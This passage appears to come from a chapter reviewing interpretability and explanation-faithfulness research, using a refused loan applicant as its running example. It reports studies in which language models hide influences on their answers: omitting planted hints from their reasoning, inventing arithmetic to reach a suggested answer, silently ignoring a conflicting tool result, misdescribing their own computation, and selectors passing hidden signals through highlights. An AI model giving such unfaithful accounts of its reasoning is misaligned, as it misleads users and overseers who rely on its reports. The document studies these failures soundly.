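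That argument supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes, but it is a good one for researchers, who refer to the same concept hundreds of times. It has little force for the applicant, who reads one letter once and, if Lage and colleagues' experiments are a guide, would read it faster with the concept spelled out. The lender should just write, "This model marks down statements that report a setback and name the month it happened." A couple of examples of statements the model marks down, and a couple of ones it doesn't, would help her more than a new word.

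This approach would fail for some patterns. If the network also marked down "My sister got married in August" but not the same sentence with "September", an accurate description would become a list of cases. A coined word wouldn't help her, because someone would have to teach it to her with the same list. It might then be most useful to tell her that the network reacts to something with no apparent bearing on her finances, and that she should ask for a person to read her statement.

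### When an ordinary word means something else

A model that has learned a new word can sometimes describe what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers, in a small version of Gemma. On average, using the word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behavior to that of the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, although none of the training examples contained a definition.

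To check the answers, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description of it and measured whether the model behaved the same way, a test they call *plug-in evaluation*. A longer description, which a second model compiled from the answers to twelve questions, moved the model 83% of the way to the target behavior on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonym.

Writers of explanations can be misled by words that affect a model in ways people wouldn't expect. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to stand for single-sentence answers, and one of the synonyms the model gave for it was "lack", though that makes no sense to a person. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a different, larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call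 "lack" a *machine-only synonym* for brevity.

A text can therefore have the right effect on a model and still mislead a person. Another example is the description of the word for wrong answers, an instruction to sound either overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused or brief and unhelpful, and to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Most people would not describe a wrong answer that way, yet the description scored 127%, higher than the trained word. Plug-in evaluation measures how a model responds to a text, and Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people could use the descriptions to predict anything.

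They also trained three words together, one each for answers that were short, full of numbers, and more probable according to a stronger Gemini model. The last is a machine concept with no everyday name. On its own, the word for it produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. Later work still treats new words mainly as a means of control. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) compares them with retraining a model. It also cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halves machine translation quality.

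### Labels for the parts of an activation

Other researchers try to translate a model's inner states into words that people already have. One tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*. At each token a network holds a long list of numbers, its activation h, and the autoencoder learns to rebuild this list as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at this token. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. A person or a language model then labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

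An *attribution graph* uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to one output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to investigate an odd answer from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. If the user asked why the answer was 491 rather than 492, a developer could give a good explanation in ordinary words by saying that the model had worked out 491 before running the tool and relied more on that earlier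 result.

It depends on correct labels, however, and an analyst who labels a feature from its strongest examples can mistake a word for a concept, just as with concept activation vectors. The features themselves may also vary with the random starting point of training, one of several failure modes of sparse autoencoders that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, but it still needs a filter to remove spurious tokens from its output.

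### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, wanted whole sentences instead of labels. Their *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a text and then tries to recover the activation from the text. It works as follows:

1. **Activation.** The researchers take the activation h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
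2. **Verbalizer.** A copy of the model receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted in place of one token's embedding. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. **Reconstructor.** A second copy, cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only the text z and produces a guess ĥ.
4. **Loss.** The error is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖h − ĥ‖², averaged over many activations.
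5. **Update.** Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better guesses from those texts.

The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

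Without training, the copies of the model cannot interpret an activation given in place of a word, and the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this warm-up the FVE is typically 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. In some early runs without the warm-up, the FVE rose while the texts became garbled.

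The texts can lead to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer. The researchers followed this lead and found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

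To test whether these texts describe something that affects the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The model usually ends the next line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text mentioned rabbits at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results, Δ. Then they pushed the model's activation at the line break in that direction:

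h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. One ended "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)". A stricter test, replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, did not change the model's behavior at all, although it did work on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

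Pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment is less open to this objection. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and pushed the activation accordingly, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit mentioned neither the number nor the word "odd", so it seems to have changed something that came before the choice of answer. But the original behavior depends on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

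### Good reconstruction and true sentences

A machine can recover much of an activation from a text even when some of the text's sentences are false, so a high FVE doesn't show that the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's text named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The text about the couplet quoted a line that wasn't in the input. False statements about the input remained common throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

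False sentences can survive because they may help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong chronicle, for example, still points it towards Korean history. When the researchers removed single claims from the texts, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, but losing a false claim that was on topic hurt more than losing an irrelevant one. For the loan applicant, "She was dismissed from a factory in spring" might be close enough to help rebuild the activation, but she would think the lender had mixed up her file with somebody else's.

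Another risk is that the text omits information. Suppose an activation consists of ten equally variable numbers, and the text lets the reconstructor recover seven of them exactly and none of the other three. The FVE would be 0.7, a good result. But if one of the missing three determined the refusal, the text would leave out the only thing the applicant asked about. Some information in a model may also be impossible to put into words, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The text could describe a pattern such as setback-M only as "setback".

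The reconstructor might also interpret these texts differently from a person, as with "lack". The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely largely on the texts' ordinary meaning. But the FVE fell substantially when they removed contradictions from the texts or cut them to two or three sentences, which are the first changes a lender would make before sending one to an applicant.

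The writing quality of these texts declined steadily during training. The researchers read them for general themes and for claims that recur over several tokens, which are more often true than isolated details. They can also compare the texts with the original input to catch false statements about what a user wrote, but not about what the model was "thinking". An applicant who received such a text would have no reason to read it as the researchers do, and would probably take every sentence as a fact about her case. The study did not test how lay readers understand the texts.

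Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely, towards work that could help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Anthropic used one such method, natural language autoencoders, in auditing Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise skepticism about individual factual claims in the texts these autoencoders produce,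 and they consider it impractical to produce a text for every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

The applicant has only her letter, so she can't investigate a doubtful claim as an auditor can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the texts to generate hypotheses and then checking these by other means, and a lender could do the same. If the texts for her statement repeatedly included a setback and a month, a developer could change "in May" to "last spring" in the statement and see whether the network's output was still a refusal. The letter could then report the test result and omit the generated text.

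## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

If an explanation says that a network refused a request because it contained the phrase "in May", a developer can test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning true of the model, by changing the phrase to "last spring" and running the network again. If the probability of refusal doesn't fall, the explanation is wrong. The result doesn't depend on whether the explanation sounds reasonable, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should depend on that.

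### Why looking sensible is no evidence

People who need an explanation of a model don't understand the model well enough to judge whether the explanation is faithful. They can only report how convincing they find it, which is its plausibility.

For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring explanations by how well they match the words that people mark as important. People mark the words that ought to matter, so most would probably mark "lost my job" as the reason for refusing the loan applicant. An explanation that highlighted those three words would then score higher than the correct one, which highlights only "lost".

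Measuring whether explanations help people do their work doesn't test whether they are true of the model, because a false explanation can also help. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlighted words look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides.

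A proper test compares what an explanation implies about the model's behavior with what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests, though they don't necessarily endorse them. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. Under this assumption, a method that explains identical behavior differently is unfaithful, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models count as evidence against attention. The assumption is doubtful because, as Rizzo and colleagues point out, a network could tell zebras from salmon by their bodies or by their surroundings and might give the same answers either way.

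Another assumption is that a model reaches similar predictions on similar inputs through similar reasoning, so a small change to the input that leaves the prediction much the same should not produce a very different explanation. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes tests of whether importance scores stay stable when the input or the model's configuration changes. But explanations can easily be stable without being faithful, as when a lender gives every applicant the same false reason.

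The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The most widely used tests, which delete words, depend on this assumption.

### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for comparing explanations, defined two measures that researchers still use. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted outcome for the text x. Then

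comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(highlight alone)

A good highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough for the prediction. (The name is confusing, since a low score means that the highlight is more nearly sufficient.) These are the results for four possible highlights of the applicant's statement:

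| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "lost" | 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.62 − 0.82 = −0.20 |
| "lost" and "new" | 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 | 0.62 − 0.62 = 0 |
| "job" | 0.62 − 0.62 = 0 | 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 |
| "new" | 0.62 − 0.82 = −0.20 | 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44 |

The sufficiency of "lost" is negative because the rest of the statement includes "new", which counts in the applicant's favor. Without "new", the model gives refusal a higher probability. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, one method also had a negative average sufficiency, −0.138, on reports of clinical trials.

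Highlighting only "lost" scores better on both measures than highlighting "lost" and "new", although the model used both words to arrive at 0.62. The tests reward a highlight for leaving out anything that counted against the prediction. This suits an applicant who asks why the lender refused her rather than approved her, but not one who wants to know how the model arrived at 0.62.

Methods that score every word need a cut-off before anyone can apply these formulas. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many words as people mark on average, or repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also score words at random for comparison. On film reviews they got the following averages, where agreement with people is 1 if a method ranks the words that people marked above all the others:

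| Source of the scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but LIME did best on both deletion tests, so a panel choosing the most sensible-looking highlights would have wrongly picked attention.

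Deletion can also miss a word that matters, because words don't always contribute independently. Suppose the lender changes its model to add 2.0 if a statement contains "lost" or "job", but only once if it contains both. The applicant's score is still 0.5. Deleting "lost" alone now changes nothing, because "job" remains, so "lost" has a comprehensiveness of 0. The same is true of "job". Only deleting both words shows that they matter.

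### Texts that nobody would write

Deleting "lost" from the applicant's statement leaves "I my job in May but started a new one in June". The loan model doesn't react to the broken grammar, but a neural network might. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that deleting words tests explanations on kinds of text that the model never saw in training and is unlikely to meet in use. If the network's probability of refusal falls, it could be because the word is missing or just because the sentence is strange.

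One fix is to replace words instead of deleting them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many researchers use a neutral placeholder, and describes a method, ReAgent, that uses plausible alternatives, such as "left" for "lost". The result then depends on which replacement is used. In *DocXEval*, a study of models that read scanned documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the replacement by experiment. They replace a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the input with each candidate and measure how well the model still performs its task.

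A "soft" version of the tests removes only part of each word. It sets some of the numbers in the word's embedding to zero at random. If the explanation gives a word the importance s, on a scale from 0 to 1, each number survives with probability

q = s in the sufficiency test

q = 1 − s in the comprehensiveness test

A word with an importance of 0.9 therefore keeps about 90% of its numbers in the first test and 10% in the second. *Noiser* (2025) prefers this version because ordinary deletion treats all the highlighted words as equally important. Removing some of a word's numbers should also disrupt the network less than removing the whole word, although a list of numbers with random gaps isn't a normal input either.

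A more drastic fix, known as ROAR, also removes the words from the training texts and retrains the model. The shortened texts then resemble the training data, but the developer has tested a new model rather than the one used to refuse the applicant.

### Shapley values

The trouble with "lost" and "job" was that the effect of deleting one depended on whether the other was there. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, deal with this by considering every combination. Sun describes them as estimates of each token's marginal contribution across coalitions of tokens. For word i in a text of n words, the value is

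φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only those words are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding word i, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added one by one.

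For the original loan model, the order makes no difference. The word "lost" always adds 2.0 and "new" always subtracts 1.0, so their Shapley values are 2.0 and −1.0, and every other word gets zero. The values add up to 1.0, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.5 and an empty statement's score of −0.5.

In the modified model, whichever of "lost" and "job" is added first raises the score by 2.0, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orderings, so each gets 1.0. This divides the credit fairly, but a reader could easily think that removing "lost" would lower the score by 1.0, when it wouldn't change the score.

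The values also depend on the starting point. SHAP compares an input with typical inputs, not an empty one. If 40% of past statements contain "lost", the word's value is 2.0 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 for the applicant, who used it, and 2.0 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8 for the neighbor, who didn't.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Calderon and Reichart found that people who use language models but don't develop them often choose SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use. It therefore matters how much such users can infer from the numbers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who uses an attribution to work out how the model behaves near one input, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. Their theorems cover every method with two properties:

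- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

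For example, suppose a model uses only income. It gives the applicant a 0.5 probability of approval and a baseline applicant with no income 0.2. Completeness then fixes the attribution for income at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The attribution is the same whether the probability rises steadily with income, so that earning more would help her, or peaks just below her income and then falls, so that earning more would hurt.

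Conversely, two models can treat every income near hers identically and still get different attributions. If one gives the baseline applicant 0.2 and the other gives him 0.8, the attributions are 0.3 and −0.3.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. Choose any attribution for a feature and any behavior near the input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model with both. It follows that for any rule that infers local behavior from such attributions alone,

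specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects the behavior when the model has it, and specificity is the probability that the rule reports no behavior when the model lacks it. Each is calculated for the least favorable model. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so it does equally well.

The theorem concerns guarantees and holds only under certain conditions. The model must be rich enough, which includes ordinary neural networks but excludes linear models, for which the attributions are reliable. The feature must also be able to take more than a few values, as income can. The presence or absence of "lost" has only two values, so the theorem does not cover it, but the model with "lost" and "job" has shown that Shapley values can mislead there too.

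Two years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg had complained that researchers kept refuting explanation methods with counterexamples. They argued that explanations simplify, so some input will always expose a mismatch with the model, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or input. A worst-case theorem is open to this complaint, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the failures are common. For one family of very simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes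 did much better on tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. A lender that wants to know whether a higher income would have helped can raise the income in the application and run the model again. This takes many runs when there are many features. For 10 features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For one applicant and a handful of questions, a few runs would be enough.

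Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. Equally good models can rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. In the paper's example, retraining a credit model with a new random seed can switch the top feature from income to debt-to-income ratio about half the time. The theorem covers a feature's importance to a whole model, not to a single prediction. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable, but the averaged ranking may not describe the one model that refused the applicant.

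### Causes and correlations

A loan model that refuses any applicant whose statement contains the word "lost" can appear to refuse people for being out of work. Suppose 80 of 100 past applicants who were out of work wrote "lost my job", and 10 of 100 others wrote "lost" about something else. The model would refuse 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the lender's records would suggest that being out of work is a strong reason for refusal. But if an analyst changed "lost my job" to "was laid off" in those 80 statements, the model would approve all 80 applicants, even though they were still out of work.

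Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that an explanation must be causal to be faithful. This also applies to explanations based on the model's internals, because a network can represent a fact, such as an applicant's employment, without using it in the decision.

One proposed minimum requirement is *order-faithfulness*, which means that if an explanation method ranks one concept above another, changing the first must have the larger effect on the model. The method doesn't have to get the exact sizes of the effects right. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies a similar test to single features, and the loan model's weights pass it. The weight on "lost" is larger in magnitude than the weight on "new", and deleting "lost" changes the probability by 0.44, compared with 0.20 for "new".

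For one text x, Gat and colleagues refine the simple comparison between a changed text and the original. The effect of changing a concept T to the value t′ becomes

effect = E[f(x′) | x, do(T = t′)] − f(x)

The *do* means that someone sets the concept's value instead of observing it. E is an average over the many ways a person could write the changed text x′. Gat and colleagues approximate it by averaging over several changed texts, which improved every method they tried.

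There is a proof that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while any method that only analyzes observed data fails in some situation. The proof of the second claim adds a hidden factor that leaves the observed data unchanged but reverses which concept has the larger effect. A method that uses only the observed data must give the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

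The first part of the theorem depends on good counterfactuals, which means someone must correctly specify which concepts influence which, and the changed texts must be right on average. Gat and colleagues got strong results on restaurant reviews when a language model wrote the changed texts, but that approach did poorly on Toker and colleagues' benchmark. Gat and colleagues also warn that careless interventions produce implausible inputs, which is also the objection to deletion. Order-faithfulness concerns average effects, so a method could satisfy it and still be wrong about one applicant. *Walk the Talk?* measures effects for a single question, which is closer to what she needs.

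Intervention still gives a lender better evidence than correlation does, because the lender controls the model and can run it on as many versions of a statement as it likes. A doctor studying the causes of a disease can't do that with a patient.

### When the tests disagree

Different tests can favor different explanations of the same prediction. For the model that adds 2.0 for "lost" or "job", the highlight "lost" has a comprehensiveness score of 0, while the longer highlight "lost", "job" and "new" has a better score of 0.24. But the shorter highlight is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with a score of −0.20 compared to 0.

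Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and *infidelity*. The last measures how well a list of attributions φ predicts changes in the score s. It is the average, over many changes I to the input, of

(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

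where φ · I is the drop in the score that the attributions predict, and the part in square brackets is the drop that occurs. Lower values are better. For the original loan model, the weights 2.0 for "lost" and −1.0 for "new" predict every deletion perfectly, so their infidelity is 0. If we ignore "new" and give it 0, the prediction is off by 1.0 whenever a deletion includes that word. Averaged over deleting "lost", deleting "new" and deleting both, the infidelity is then 2/3. Infidelity penalizes an explanation for omitting "new", and the deletion tests reward it for the same omission.

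None of these calculations contains a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement to be "faithful" is not fully specified. Someone still has to decide how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine them. "The word 'lost' is why we refused you rather than approved you" and "these are the contributions of each word" are both true of the loan model, but they need different tests. Shanklin and colleagues studied the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants, using a procedure proposed by a bank, and found that the setting justifies some of these choices but leaves others open.

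Some disagreement comes from poor measures. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight datasets using 17 measures of quality. Several of the faithfulness measures agreed moderately or strongly with one another, but two measures, infidelity and monotonicity, gave unreliable results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites less encouraging earlier results from Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular measures correlated only weakly and that the method ranked highest by one measure often came last on another. The 2026 paper recommends that researchers use several measures and report where they disagree.

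Many researchers still use comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them because they take little compute and because Chan and colleagues, comparing them with four other measures, found that they favored more faithful explanations. According to Shanklin and colleagues, that study counted how often a measure rated faithful explanations above random ones. This test is useful but easier than the choice a lender is more likely to face, between two sensible highlights.

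### Highlights that carry a hidden signal

Some models avoid the need for these tests by making the highlight part of the computation. A *selector* reads the whole text and picks some words, and then a *predictor* makes the decision from those words alone:

prediction = predictor(h ⊙ x), where h = selector(x)

Here h is a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected positions, and h ⊙ x is the text with everything else hidden. DeYoung and colleagues considered such highlights inherently faithful and didn't apply their deletion tests to them, because the predictor can't use the hidden words.

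Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found that these highlights can still mislead. They took three published designs of this kind and trained a separate network to guess each model's decision from h alone, which gives the positions of the highlighted words but not the words themselves. For one design, the guesses on film reviews were right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. On news stories with four possible topics, the highest accuracy was 42%, against 25% by chance.

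A selector could therefore encode its own decision in the positions of the words it highlights. In the loan case, it might highlight a word near the start of the statement to signal a refusal and one near the end to signal an approval. The applicant would see "lost" highlighted because it is her second word, but she would assume that its meaning mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*, one that carries information in a way its reader would not suspect.

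Highlighted text could also reveal the decision through features other than its position. Another experiment tested whether the decision could be guessed from the length of the highlighted text and how many capital letters and punctuation marks it contained. For film reviews, the guesses were correct 58% of the time, compared with 51% using the same counts from the full review, so the selection had strengthened the signal.

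Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove the predictors used the hidden signals. Positions may be informative for other reasons, for example if critics tend to put complaints near the end. On reports of clinical trials, the guesses for one design were no better than chance. But nothing in the training prevents a selector and predictor from communicating this way, and the usual definition of a faithful highlight doesn't rule it out.

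### The dominant selector

A selector can also make the decision itself and then highlight words that will lead the predictor to the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and classifies this one as negative on that basis. But its training also rewarded it for highlighting the kind of words that people choose, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the predictor returns a negative verdict.

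The predictor saw only "disappointed", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive. A reader of the highlight would think the verdict came from an innocent misreading of one word. Intervening on the full text, as Gat and colleagues recommend, would reveal the real reason, but checking what the predictor received would not.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to a mismatch between the causes of the prediction (here, the selector chose some words and the predictor used them) and the intent that people read into those causes. People usually take a highlight either as a summary made before any decision or as evidence for a decision already made. Training the selector on the final task doesn't guarantee that the highlight is either one. Their criterion, *aligned faithfulness*, therefore requires the explanation to describe the causes correctly and the model to behave as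 readers will assume from that description.

They reject the easier solution of making highlights more plausible. A person who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not necessarily to be persuaded that it was right. When the model is wrong, they compare helping the person understand the decision to making an honest mistake, and persuading the person that it was right to telling a lie.

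### Predict, select, verify

Their remedy changes the order of the steps:

1. **Predict.** The predictor reads the full text and decides. For the applicant, the probability is 0.62 and the decision is to refuse.
2. **Select.** The selector proposes a highlight.
3. **Verify.** The predictor reads only the highlight, which must lead to the same decision. "Lost" alone gives 0.82 and passes, but "new" alone gives 0.18 and fails.

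The selector can no longer influence the decision, because the predictor has already made it. The model also loses no accuracy, whereas models that select first often lose some. On film reviews, the three designs made 13–22% more errors than similar models that read the whole text. The predictor still has to handle fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg include randomly highlighted texts in its training, which also helps with the problem of unnatural inputs.

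The check shows only that the highlighted words would produce the same decision by themselves. "Disappointed" might pass by producing a negative verdict alone, even if "Iran" had been the deciding word in the full review. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that a highlight supports the decision, not that it contains all the evidence. A lender using this method could truthfully write "These words alone would also have led to a refusal", but not "We refused you because of these words".

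Many highlights can pass, so the method uses a contrast to choose among them. The user names the outcome they expected and marks the words they think support it. If the predictor produces that outcome from those words alone, a search finds the smallest addition that restores the original decision. For example, the applicant might mark "started a new one in June" as grounds for approval. The loan model approves that fragment, with a refusal probability of 0.18. Adding "lost" raises the probability to 0.62 and restores the refusal, which no other single word from her statement does.

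## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A lender that uses a large language model can get an explanation by asking for one. Given the applicant's statement, the model might answer "refuse" and add, "She was recently out of work, so her income may be unstable." The applicant could easily follow this *self-explanation*, and unlike the texts that natural language autoencoders produce from a network's activations, it requires no access to the model's internals. But she can't tell whether it is true. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people often explain refused loans by unstable incomes, so the model might write this sentence regardless of what led to the refusal.

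### Before the answer or after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. The order of the explanation and the answer therefore matters. If x is the applicant's statement, e the explanation and a the answer, the model produces the two together with probability

P(e | x) × P(a | x, e) when the explanation comes first

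P(a | x) × P(e | x, a) when the answer comes first

In the first case the answer depends on e, so the reasoning can influence the decision. Researchers call this reasoning a *chain of thought*. In the second case the model writes "refuse" before it starts to explain, so the explanation can't have contributed to the decision, though it may still accurately describe what did.

A developer can test reasoning that a model writes before its answer by editing it. Suppose the model writes "She was recently out of work", and the developer changes this to "She has worked without a break". If the model still refuses, the original sentence may have had little to do with the refusal. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) call a chain of thought *causal* if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. They note that a causal chain can still be unfaithful,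 because it may omit other influences on the answer.

The test can also miss a step that the model did use. Barez and colleagues report that networks often have several routes to the same answer, and that one can take over when another is blocked. In one of their examples, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12, and still answers 12 after someone deletes that step. They conclude that the model wasn't relying on the step. If another route took over, though, the deletion only shows that the step wasn't necessary, as with the loan model that adds 2.0 for either "lost" or "job".

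Editing a justification written after the answer can't change that answer, so the developer has to change the applicant's statement or look inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that the model combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

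### Hints that go unmentioned

Much of the case against self-explanations comes from experiments in which researchers introduced something that changed the answer, then checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Barez and colleagues review the best-known of these experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning to support it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the reasoning never mentioned the order of the options.

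In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted hints about the answer in prompts to newer models, which were trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case from the review, a prompt suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and the model invented arithmetic that led to 4.

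Similarly, in the loan example, an officer might paste in the statement and add, "I'd refuse this one." If the model refuses because of that remark but cites unstable income, the applicant gets a reason she can understand, but disputing it won't help her.

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. They also expect the problem to persist, because a transformer computes along many paths at once and a step-by-step text can follow only one. This argument is weaker than the experiments, because any explanation short enough to read omits most of the computation, and Barez and colleagues accept that a useful chain of thought need not match the computation piece by piece.

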